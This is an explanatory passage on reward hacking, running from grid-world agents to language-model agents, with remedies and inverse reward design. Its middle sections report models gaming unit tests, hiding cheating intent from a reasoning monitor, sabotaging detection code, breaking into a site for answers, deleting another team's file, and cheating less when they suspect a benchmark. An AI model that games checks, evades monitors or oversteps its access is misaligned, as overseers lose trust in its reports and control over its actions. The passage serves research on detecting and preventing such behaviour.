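The trained agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs at both settings. With a reward of 20, it had learned the best policy for a bad reward, so more training would not help. With a reward of 5, it had learned to enter a pit because the pits are closer than the goal and end the episode, so it rarely got far enough to find the larger reward. More exploration, or starting some episodes near the goal, could fix this. Jueng reports first mistaking the case with a reward of 5 for reward hacking.

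The discount factor can change the result of this comparison. With a pit reward of 9 and no discounting, the return is 9.3 for the goal and 8.7 for the pit, so the learning would seem to be at fault. With the discount factor used in training, the return is 6.38 for the goal and 7.43 for the pit, so the fault is in the reward.

A reward of 5 for falling into a pit is still a mistake, because an agent that maximized its reward would head for a pit if someone blocked the way to the goal. So a designer who finds a fault in the learning should also check the reward.

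### Faulty rewards and faulty environments

An agent can also earn a high return because the simulator contains a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including 16 newly documented ones from the researchers involved. It separates cases where the agent exploits a badly chosen reward from cases where the reward may be right but the environment allows an unintended way to earn it.

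Researchers found a fault in their reward while training agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. At one point, they rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units' shields are designed to recover over time, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

In early experiments without these extra rewards, the agents' returns rose and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent program took over and fought for them. A separate record of victories would not have revealed this, because the victories were real. The researchers changed how the program handled the boundary.

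In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classed this as a faulty reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving instead of enclosing the playing area. Whether a failure counts as a faulty reward therefore depends partly on which part the designer chooses to fix. Here the researchers both enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

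Distinguishing simulator faults from reward faults is still useful when an agent will later work outside its simulator. In one experiment, an agent practised the video game Doom inside a neural network that predicted what the game would do next. It found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs by exploiting errors in the network, so the movements would fail in the real game. A designer can test for this by repeating the behaviour in the intended environment. The simulator needs fixing if the behaviour no longer earns a high return, and the reward needs fixing if it still does but isn't what the designer wants.

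Some faulty rewards are hard to replace. NetHack is a dungeon game that agents almost never win, so researchers usually train them on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. Rewarding only a win would remove this incentive, but the agents would have almost nothing to learn from.

### How well the remedies work

A designer who cannot fix the reward can try to detect bad policies before using them. Pan and colleagues built a test for this, called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which performs acceptably, and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. Their detectors run the unknown policy and measure how much its choice of actions differs from the trusted policy's in the same situations.

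A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Across five tasks, the three detectors scored between 45 and 89 percent, and each scored below 60 percent on at least one task. On the merging task with average speed as the proxy, they scored 53, 55 and 71 percent. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so even the better scores are uncertain.

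How much a policy differs from the trusted one is also an unreliable sign of a fault. A policy can differ because it is better, and the insulin results show that small differences in actions can add up to serious harm. Using the detector's score during training could also teach the agent to avoid detection without behaving better.

Another option is to penalise or forbid a known exploit. Osei did this in the cleaning grid world, where the agent had hidden dirt under a rug. Training now subtracted 2 from the reward each time the agent covered a patch of dirt, and another 2 if it ended the episode still carrying dirt. The new agent scored 23 on the sensor's count, the same as before, but delivered two of the four patches to the bin instead of none.

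Along with the penalty, training now included demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the original agent, so the demonstrations were probably essential. Osei also tested the agent on only one layout.

Osei proves a stronger result for a strict limit on the cost. Each patch of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is covered, delivered or still in the robot's grip at the end, so

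increase in sensor count = patches delivered + cost

If the program stops the agent before its cost can exceed K, the number of patches delivered is at least the increase in the sensor count minus K. Osei has not trained an agent with such a limit. The limit would rule out cheating beyond K but would not make the agent clean, because an agent that does nothing also satisfies it. The proof works because the designer knows every way to fool the sensor. As *Correlated Proxies* points out, constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

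A designer who cannot list the exploits might instead reduce the value of rewards that seem unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five separate estimates of each action's value and also asks three simulated people to rate the reward. The agent then chooses actions by the score

(average value estimate) / (1 + disagreement between estimates + disagreement between people)

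In a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that gave misleading rewards, this reduced visits to the traps over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274, or by 93.6 percent. In another comparison in the same paper, with the same grid size and number of episodes, there were only 10 visits with the method, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

The simulated people also made the problem easier, because one of them gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, and the resulting disagreement marked the places to avoid. Real people might all misjudge a trap in the same way and so not disagree. The result from a smaller grid is more informative. There, using only the disagreement between value estimates reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4.

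In the smaller grid, the full method's average true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary training. But −4.0 is exactly the penalty for taking the maximum 40 steps without reaching the goal, which suggests that the agent avoided traps but rarely completed the task. The formula also has a weakness when values are negative. If total disagreement is 1, it turns a value of 4 into 2, as intended, but it also turns −4 into −2, making an uncertain bad action look better.

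## Rewards written as tests for language-model agents

Developers also train large language models on hand-written rewards. A program checks the model's answer and returns a number, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This method, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks whose results a program can check, mainly mathematics and coding. It is now a standard part of training models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

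### How a program scores an answer

The program checks a mathematics answer by looking for it in an agreed place, such as inside a box. For code, each unit test supplies an input and compares the output with an expected value. A format rule may add a smaller reward, for example when the model puts its reasoning between two fixed markers and its answer after them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach widely known in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, using only rewards for accuracy and format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company did not use a learned reward model here because the policy might learn to exploit it during large-scale training, and because retraining it would take extra computation and complicate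 the process. A program that only compares the model's numerical answer with the correct one gives no credit for length or a confident tone.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checkers of this kind reward the final result and ignore the steps that led to it. A guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a careful derivation if both end in the same number.

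Training usually compares several attempts at the same problem. A common method makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. For example, if a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. If only one passes, it is 0.875 above the average, and training reinforces whatever that attempt did.

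### Passing the tests without solving the task

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest product of any two numbers in a list. The reward is 1 if the function passes three tests: [1, 2, 3] should give 6, [5, 4, 1] should give 20, and [2, 2] should give 4. All three programs in this table earn the full reward. The last two columns show what they return for lists that are not in the tests.

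| Program | The three tests | 3, 7 (correct: 21) | −10, −9, 1 (correct: 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the two largest numbers, then the two smallest, and returns the larger product | Pass | 21 | 90 |
| Multiplies the two largest numbers | Pass | 21 | −9 |
| Returns 6, 20 or 4 for the lists in the tests and 0 for any other list | Pass | 0 | 0 |

The program that multiplies the two largest numbers contains an ordinary mistake, because its author forgot that two negative numbers have a positive product. The program that returns stored answers doesn't attempt the task. More tests would expose both. Almost any new list would expose the stored answers, but the designer has to think of negative numbers to catch the mistake.

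Suppose whoever wrote the tests typed 21 instead of 20 for the list 5, 4, 1. The correct program fails, and so does the one with the mistake. The program with stored answers would pass with one number changed. If seven of eight attempts are honest and the eighth cheats by returning 21 for that list, training reinforces only the eighth.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* on this idea. They changed the tests for existing coding problems to contradict the written task. No honest solution can pass, so a model's pass rate is its cheating rate, and nobody has to judge the model's intent. In one version, which put a single wrong expected value in tests for repairs to real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks. This figure applies only when a model cannot succeed honestly. A model has less to gain from cheating on an ordinary task, where honest work can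 also pass.

### What models learn from training that rewards cheating

In a 2025 OpenAI study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it had to make unit tests pass. The model learned two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task: ending the program before the tests ran, and marking the tests as skipped. It often stated its plan openly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes one such passage from the study: "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

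The researchers had a second model, GPT-4o, look for these two shortcuts. It caught 95 percent of them when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then lowered the reward when the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training, the agent kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed it. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers to use such a monitor to find faults in the reward, but not to make its output part of the reward.

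Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks leads to misconduct elsewhere. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also showed more misconduct of other kinds in tests, although nothing in the training rewarded that misconduct. When the researchers asked it to write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. Further training on human preferences removed the misconduct from ordinary conversations but not from more complex tasks.

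The study shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

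Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the effect in models that other people had trained. In eight settings, they compared four pairs of publicly available models, each pair being the same model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In one setting, the model had to complete a set of office tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. A program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, and the researchers counted an invented answer as cheating.

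In all four pairs, the later model cheated more, at a rate 32 to 170 percent higher than the earlier model's. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The larger increase for code fits the idea that the models learned to cheat from coding tasks in training. But part of the increase reflects greater ability, because some of the earlier models struggled to make any progress in the harder settings and so could not cheat there.

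### Scores that rise whatever the reward

In 2025 another experiment raised the question of what these rewards teach. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
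| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are good, and Shao and colleagues traced the gain from them to a detail of the training algorithm. To keep learning stable, the algorithm limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer, and this limit happens to favour answers that the model already tends to give. When they removed the limit, the gain from random rewards disappeared. Before training, this model already tended to write out its reasoning as computer code, and its answers tended to be better when it did. Training made it do this more often, even with the spurious rewards.

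The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases. It never did so on a set of problems published after the model, so it had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 questions before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

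So the experiment shows that a rising score on the task metric is weak evidence for a reward if the model could already produce the answers, not that the reward is unimportant. A developer can train a second copy of the model on random rewards to see how much of the gain remains.

### Cheating rates in 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, published Rogero's survey in September 2026. Rogero concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, though studies disagree on whether they cheat more often. In the most serious case in the survey, from July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to a test. Like Krakovna's list, these incidents do not show how common cheating is.

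The UK AI Security Institute published cheating rates for five models in July. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and The Decoder, in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, both covered the results. The models had to find hidden strings of text by breaking into simulated computer systems, under rules that banned some methods. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Typical violations were looking up a solution on the internet and attacking a system outside the exercise.

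The institute treats these rates as lower bounds, because the language model that checked the runs may have missed some cases. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

Another test used similar exercises but reported a much higher figure. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 tasks for the security company Dreadnode and found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes. Much of the difference arises because this figure is a share of passes rather than of all runs. The models passed 41.5 percent of their runs on average and solved 26.1 percent without cheating, so they passed by cheating in 15.4 percent of all runs, which is close to the institute's figure for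 GPT-5.4.

In early December, the TechRadar article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

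GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the models took the same test, so their rates are comparable, and the gap between the lowest and highest is too wide to be chance.

The low rates probably have more to do with differences in how companies train their models than with how new the models are. Gray Swan's November report on Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen gives a rate of 18.6 percent, while Gemini 4 Neon, tested in the same month, had a rate of 8.0 percent. The UK institute reached a similar view of its own results, which showed no clear link between a model's ability and its cheating rate.

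An equally weighted average over 25 scenarios can also hide a fault concentrated in one of them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 4 percent, the same as a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company that wants to use the model for work like that in the one scenario would need to know which of the two it had.

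Rates from different tests are not comparable, even when they describe the same behaviour:

| Test | Models | The rate is a share of | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, from The Decoder | 5 | All runs | 7.8 to 14.1 percent |
| Kouremetis | 22 | Passes | 37.1 percent on average |
| Software repairs, audited by the company Cursor, from Rogero | 1 | Passes | 63 percent |
| Gray Swan | 20 | All runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8 to 62.8 percent |

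Cursor's figure counts repairs for which Claude Opus 4.8 Max looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Someone who wants a model that can fix new faults would call this cheating, but a company that only wants its software repaired might not mind.

Developers publish their own rates of cheating in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence that recent models still cheat. Such rates can show whether a company's models are improving if the company keeps its test the same, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic published rates for its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models with few details and did not release the test, so nobody outside Anthropic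 could run other companies' models on it.

A low cheating rate may also depend on how the test looks to the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from one deliberately tempting task, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative. On the wider benchmark that the task came from, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, although both models had the same rate on Gray Swan's test.

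### Agents that see each other's work

In all these tests, the agent worked alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments, many of them in teams. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench*, and most experiments used the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna. The instructions forbade the agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

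Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 percent of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced this difference to a sentence that only the teams received, which stated that the program would count a submission as accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The task and the rule against cheating were the same with or without the sentence.

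Agents in a team could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a cheat that the program had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that the file also shows them a method that passes. The reviewer experiment suggests that seeing a method can lead agents to cheat even without permission.

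The habit of cheating carried over to a second problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when these networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

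Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had one faulty test, so the study measures how readily cheating spreads once it has begun, not how often it begins in ordinary work. It does show that a model's cheating rate depends on the setting. With the same rule in its instructions, the same model cheated in anywhere from a few percent of runs to nearly all of them.

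### Repairing the tests

The most direct remedy is to correct the tests, especially those with wrong expected values. If honest work cannot pass a task, training can only reinforce cheating. Developers can also block easy shortcuts, for example by preventing the agent from changing the test files. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects past cases of cheating on benchmarks, identifies eight recurring flaws, and turns them into a checklist for people who write such tests.

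Making the environment harder to exploit can work well. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured cheating rates of 0 to 13.9 percent for 13 models on multi-step tasks. Making the environment harder to exploit lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points. But a capable agent may look for another way to cheat. Rogero reports that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

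Another option is to hide some tests from the agent. In the example of the largest product, a hidden test with the list 3, 7 would catch the program with stored answers, and *ImpossibleBench* found that hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero. Hidden tests are less useful for telling a cheat from an honest mistake, because both programs in the example fail on negative numbers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model reading the code was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests added little to its judgements. Efroni (2026) is more doubtful about such judges, human or automated, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants known loopholes in each task, and a program can record when an agent uses one. This method counts uses of the planted loopholes exactly but misses any other cheating.

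For work that no set of tests can cover, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade the answer. A rubric for the largest product might include whether the function calculates its result and whether it handles negative numbers. Anyone can read the hand-written criteria, but a model decides whether an answer meets them, which brings back the weakness that DeepSeek avoided by using programs. Wang, Tian and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings in which a model can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

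### Changing the instructions

An easier approach is to ask the model not to cheat. In a June 2025 test by the evaluator METR, whose results Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, 80 percent when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95 percent when METR asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. Newer models respond better. In Kouremetis's study, a warning with a list of forbidden actions and a penalty of automatic failure cut what the study calls cheat propensity from 33.0 to 8.5 percent on average. With these instructions, eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they did without them.

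Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that letting the model give up also helps. Without that option, a model given an impossible task can only fail or cheat. In Vaid's experiments, the agents could stop and explain, and a note that the test was faulty roughly halved copying in two of the three models that received it. In the third, GPT-5.6 Luna, copying fell only from 95 to 81 percent.

Anthropic's researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, in more than 99 percent of cases, but its misconduct on other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers argue that a model which cheats with permission is following instructions, so training does not teach it to ignore what people want. Rogero adds that the effect is poorly understood and that later work has found gaps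 in it. The method also does not fix the faulty reward, and the model may not have learned the task that the tests were meant to teach.

### Penalties and their size

If a monitor can recognise cheating during training, the designer can subtract a penalty for it. *hacktrace* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, whose reward for each attempt was

R − λψ

R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise; ψ is the monitor's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the code is to be a cheat; and λ is the size of the penalty. An honest attempt that fails earns 0 if ψ is 0, and a cheat that passes earns 1 − λ if ψ is 1. With λ = 0.5, the detected cheat earns 0.5, which is more than the honest failure earns. With λ = 1, both earn 0, but the cheat earns more if its ψ is even slightly below 1. The penalty must be above 1 for a detected cheat to earn less than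 an honest failure.

The results matched this arithmetic. The team trained the model for 120 steps with each of two monitors, then examined the code that passed on 60 new problems. With λ = 0.5, cheats made up 81 percent of the passes with one monitor and 53 percent with the other. With λ = 1, the shares were between 30 and 39 percent, and stronger penalties suppressed the cheating.

When the monitor is wrong, a large penalty can teach the model to avoid correct solutions that look suspicious. If the monitor gives an honest solution a score of 0.4, that solution receives a reward of 0.6 with λ = 1 but only 0.2 with λ = 2. With λ = 3 it receives −0.2, less than an honest failure that raises no suspicion.

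Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the general argument that training can favour breaking a safety rule if doing so brings more expected reward than keeping it, even after penalties for detected violations. Knox and colleagues made the same argument about self-driving cars, where a crash penalty that looked large still left reckless driving worthwhile. A designer of rewards for language models also has to compare expected returns, and the amount a model can gain by cheating differs from task to task.

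Hu and colleagues avoid choosing a penalty. Their method, GRAFT, adds a separate set of parameters to the model. When a monitor flags an attempt as a cheat, training changes only these added parameters. The developers delete them afterwards, which removes what the model learned from the flagged attempts. In the experiments, this prevented cheating, including kinds that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the task. Hu and colleagues have so far tried GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors.

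## Treating the written reward as evidence of what was meant

People write a reward function with certain situations in mind. A designer who expects a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths will think about how much worse grass is than dirt, but not about lava. If the robot later meets lava, the reward function still returns a number, but that number doesn't reflect any decision by the designer. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true objective, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

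People interpret each other's words in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same thinking to language-model agents. It describes a user's prompt as an incomplete record of what the user wants, one that leaves out requirements the user took for granted and options the user had already rejected.

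### How the inference works

The method needs a model of how designers choose rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true objective:

P(written reward | true objective) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The formula uses ∝, meaning "proportional to", because the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1 over all the rewards the designer could have written. β represents the designer's skill. If β is 0, the designer picks a reward at random, so the choice is no evidence of what they meant. If β is very large, the designer almost always picks one of the rewards with the highest V.

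Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(true objective | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true objective) × P(true objective)

The last term measures how plausible the objective was before anyone wrote a reward. The result is a probability for every possible true objective instead of a single reward.

### The lava example

Suppose a training map has two routes to a robot's target, one over six squares of dirt and the other over four squares of grass. The designer writes a reward of −1 for each dirt square, −2 for each grass square and 0 for lava, which is not on the map. The dirt route totals −6 and the grass route −8, so the robot takes the dirt route, as the designer intended.

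Suppose there are six possible true objectives. Each gives −1 for dirt, either −2 or −1 for grass, and −10, 0 or 10 for lava. Suppose also that all six are equally likely at first, that the designer could have written any of them as the reward, and that β is 1.

If grass is truly worth −2, the dirt route is better by 2 points, and the designer writes a reward that leads to the dirt route with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or about 0.88. If grass is truly worth −1, the grass route returns −4, and that probability falls to 0.12. The written reward therefore raises the probability that grass is worth −2 from 50 to 88 percent. The three possible values for lava each keep a probability of one-third, because lava doesn't affect the return of either route. If the designer were more skilful, the 88 percent would be closer to 100, but the probabilities for lava would stay the same.

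The robot then gets a new map. A direct route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses six squares of dirt.

| True value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| 10 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −12 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the written reward drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the average reward across all the possible objectives does too, because the −10 and the 10 cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner, which picks the route with the best worst case, in this example the detour.

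"Inverse Reward Design" tested this approach in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. Robots that inferred the intended reward from the written one and used a risk-averse planner entered the lava much less often than robots that maximised the written reward.

The same method helped when two sensors gave conflicting readings. In training, both sensors identified every kind of terrain correctly, so a reward based on either one led to the same behaviour. On the test maps, one sensor identified some squares as the target and the other identified them as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for these squares, while the cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target.

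In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and instead received 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The method worked about as well as before when the reward was a weighted sum of these numbers. All the robots did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. Robots that maximised the written reward did badly because the program could mistake lava for the target. The inference became harder because it had to use a weighted sum of the original 50 numbers to explain behaviour based on the classifications. The researchers chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random, so these experiments test the inference and the planner but not the assumption about how people write rewards.

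### Where the assumptions fail

The method assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment. This assumption fails in CoastRunners, because the score led the agent to circle in the lagoon during training. Under the method, circling would count as evidence of what the researchers wanted. The same would happen with the Hungry-Thirsty reward that led the agent to drink forever.

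The model also treats a designer's mistakes as random, but the people in Booth and colleagues' study often made the same mistake because they judged how good each condition was without considering how long the agent would spend in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such systematic errors as a topic for future work.

The true objective must also be among the candidates, or close to one of them. Each candidate is a weighted sum of chosen features. If the features were the amounts of red, green and blue in each square, probably no weighted sum would come close to the true objective. A penalty for red, for example, would apply to brown dirt as well as to lava.

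The method is also hard to compute. To make the probabilities add up to 1, the program must work out the best behaviour for every reward the designer could have written. This is easy with six rewards and two routes, but ten features with ten possible weights each give ten billion rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the calculation with a random sample of rewards, or treat the behaviour the written reward produces as if the designer had demonstrated it.

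Even when the inference is right, a robot that avoids lava because its value is unknown will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. How cautious the robot is depends on the baseline the planner compares each route with. If the planner gives staying put a value of zero under every candidate reward function, the robot moves only when some route has a positive return under all of them. In a completely unfamiliar place, it may never move. In an early comparison, the team got the best results by measuring each route against typical behaviour in training. They suspect this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the best baseline to vary from task to task.

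Caution can make an agent safer, but it does not tell the agent what lava is worth. Only the designer can supply that.

### Asking the designer for more

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses a flight-booking program to show how little a single reward reveals about what its designer meant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first writes a reward with a penalty of 1 per dollar, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty of 5 per stop, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. Later the program books a cheap overnight flight because she never penalized those.

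Her final reward shows that she likes the $7 flight best, but not how she would rank the others. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the program give her a choice between two rewards that ignore stops. The first leads to the $6 flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

Several small questions like this can reveal more than a single large one. A perfect designer who picks the best of four rewards gives one of four possible answers, while comparing the rewards in pairs can reveal the full ranking, which is one of 24. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five answers to randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method did. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results further.

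A designer can also write a separate reward for each environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, treat each of these rewards as evidence and multiply the probabilities. In the lava example, suppose the designer also sees the second map and writes a reward for it that leads to the detour. The probability that lava is worth −10 then rises from one-third to about 99 percent. The two rewards need not agree, because each only has to work on its own map.

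Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who set the weights with sliders. Thirty people worked on five grid worlds, and another 60 worked on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone wrote both a separate reward for each environment and a single reward for all of them. Across the two studies, writing the separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average. Combining them also produced a reward with 69.8 percent less regret in new environments than the single reward, where regret is the true return lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

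The inference alone could have produced part of this gain, so Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the single rewards that people had written for all the environments together. This reduced regret, which is some evidence that the method works with rewards written by people, but regret was still lower with the separate rewards.

The advantage of separate rewards depended on how well the problem divided into simpler ones. In further studies with five types of terrain, separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four types, and made little difference when each contained two or all five. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the time saved was no longer statistically significant, though regret was still lower.

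The participants also had an easier job than most designers, because the screen showed them the path the robot should take. The studies therefore measure how well people turn a known behaviour into numbers. A designer who has never thought of lava will leave it out of the map, and the studies don't test for that omission.

### Searching for situations where the reward misleads

A program can look for such maps. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) start with a designer's reward for a few environments and infer how likely each possible true objective is. The program then searches many other environments for the one where a new reward from the designer would most reduce the uncertainty. The designer watches the behavior that the current reward produces there and revises the reward. In the lava example, another map of dirt paths would add no information, but a map with a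 lava shortcut would show whether lava is worth −10 or one of the two higher values.

The researchers tested the program on a simplified driving task in which a car had to move to the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared the environments it chose with environments chosen at random and with those that had the most obstacles close to the car. With simulated designers, the program's choices led to better rewards than either alternative. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds. The rewards they designed using the program's environments led to the fewest violations, such as collisions, driving off the road or stopping.

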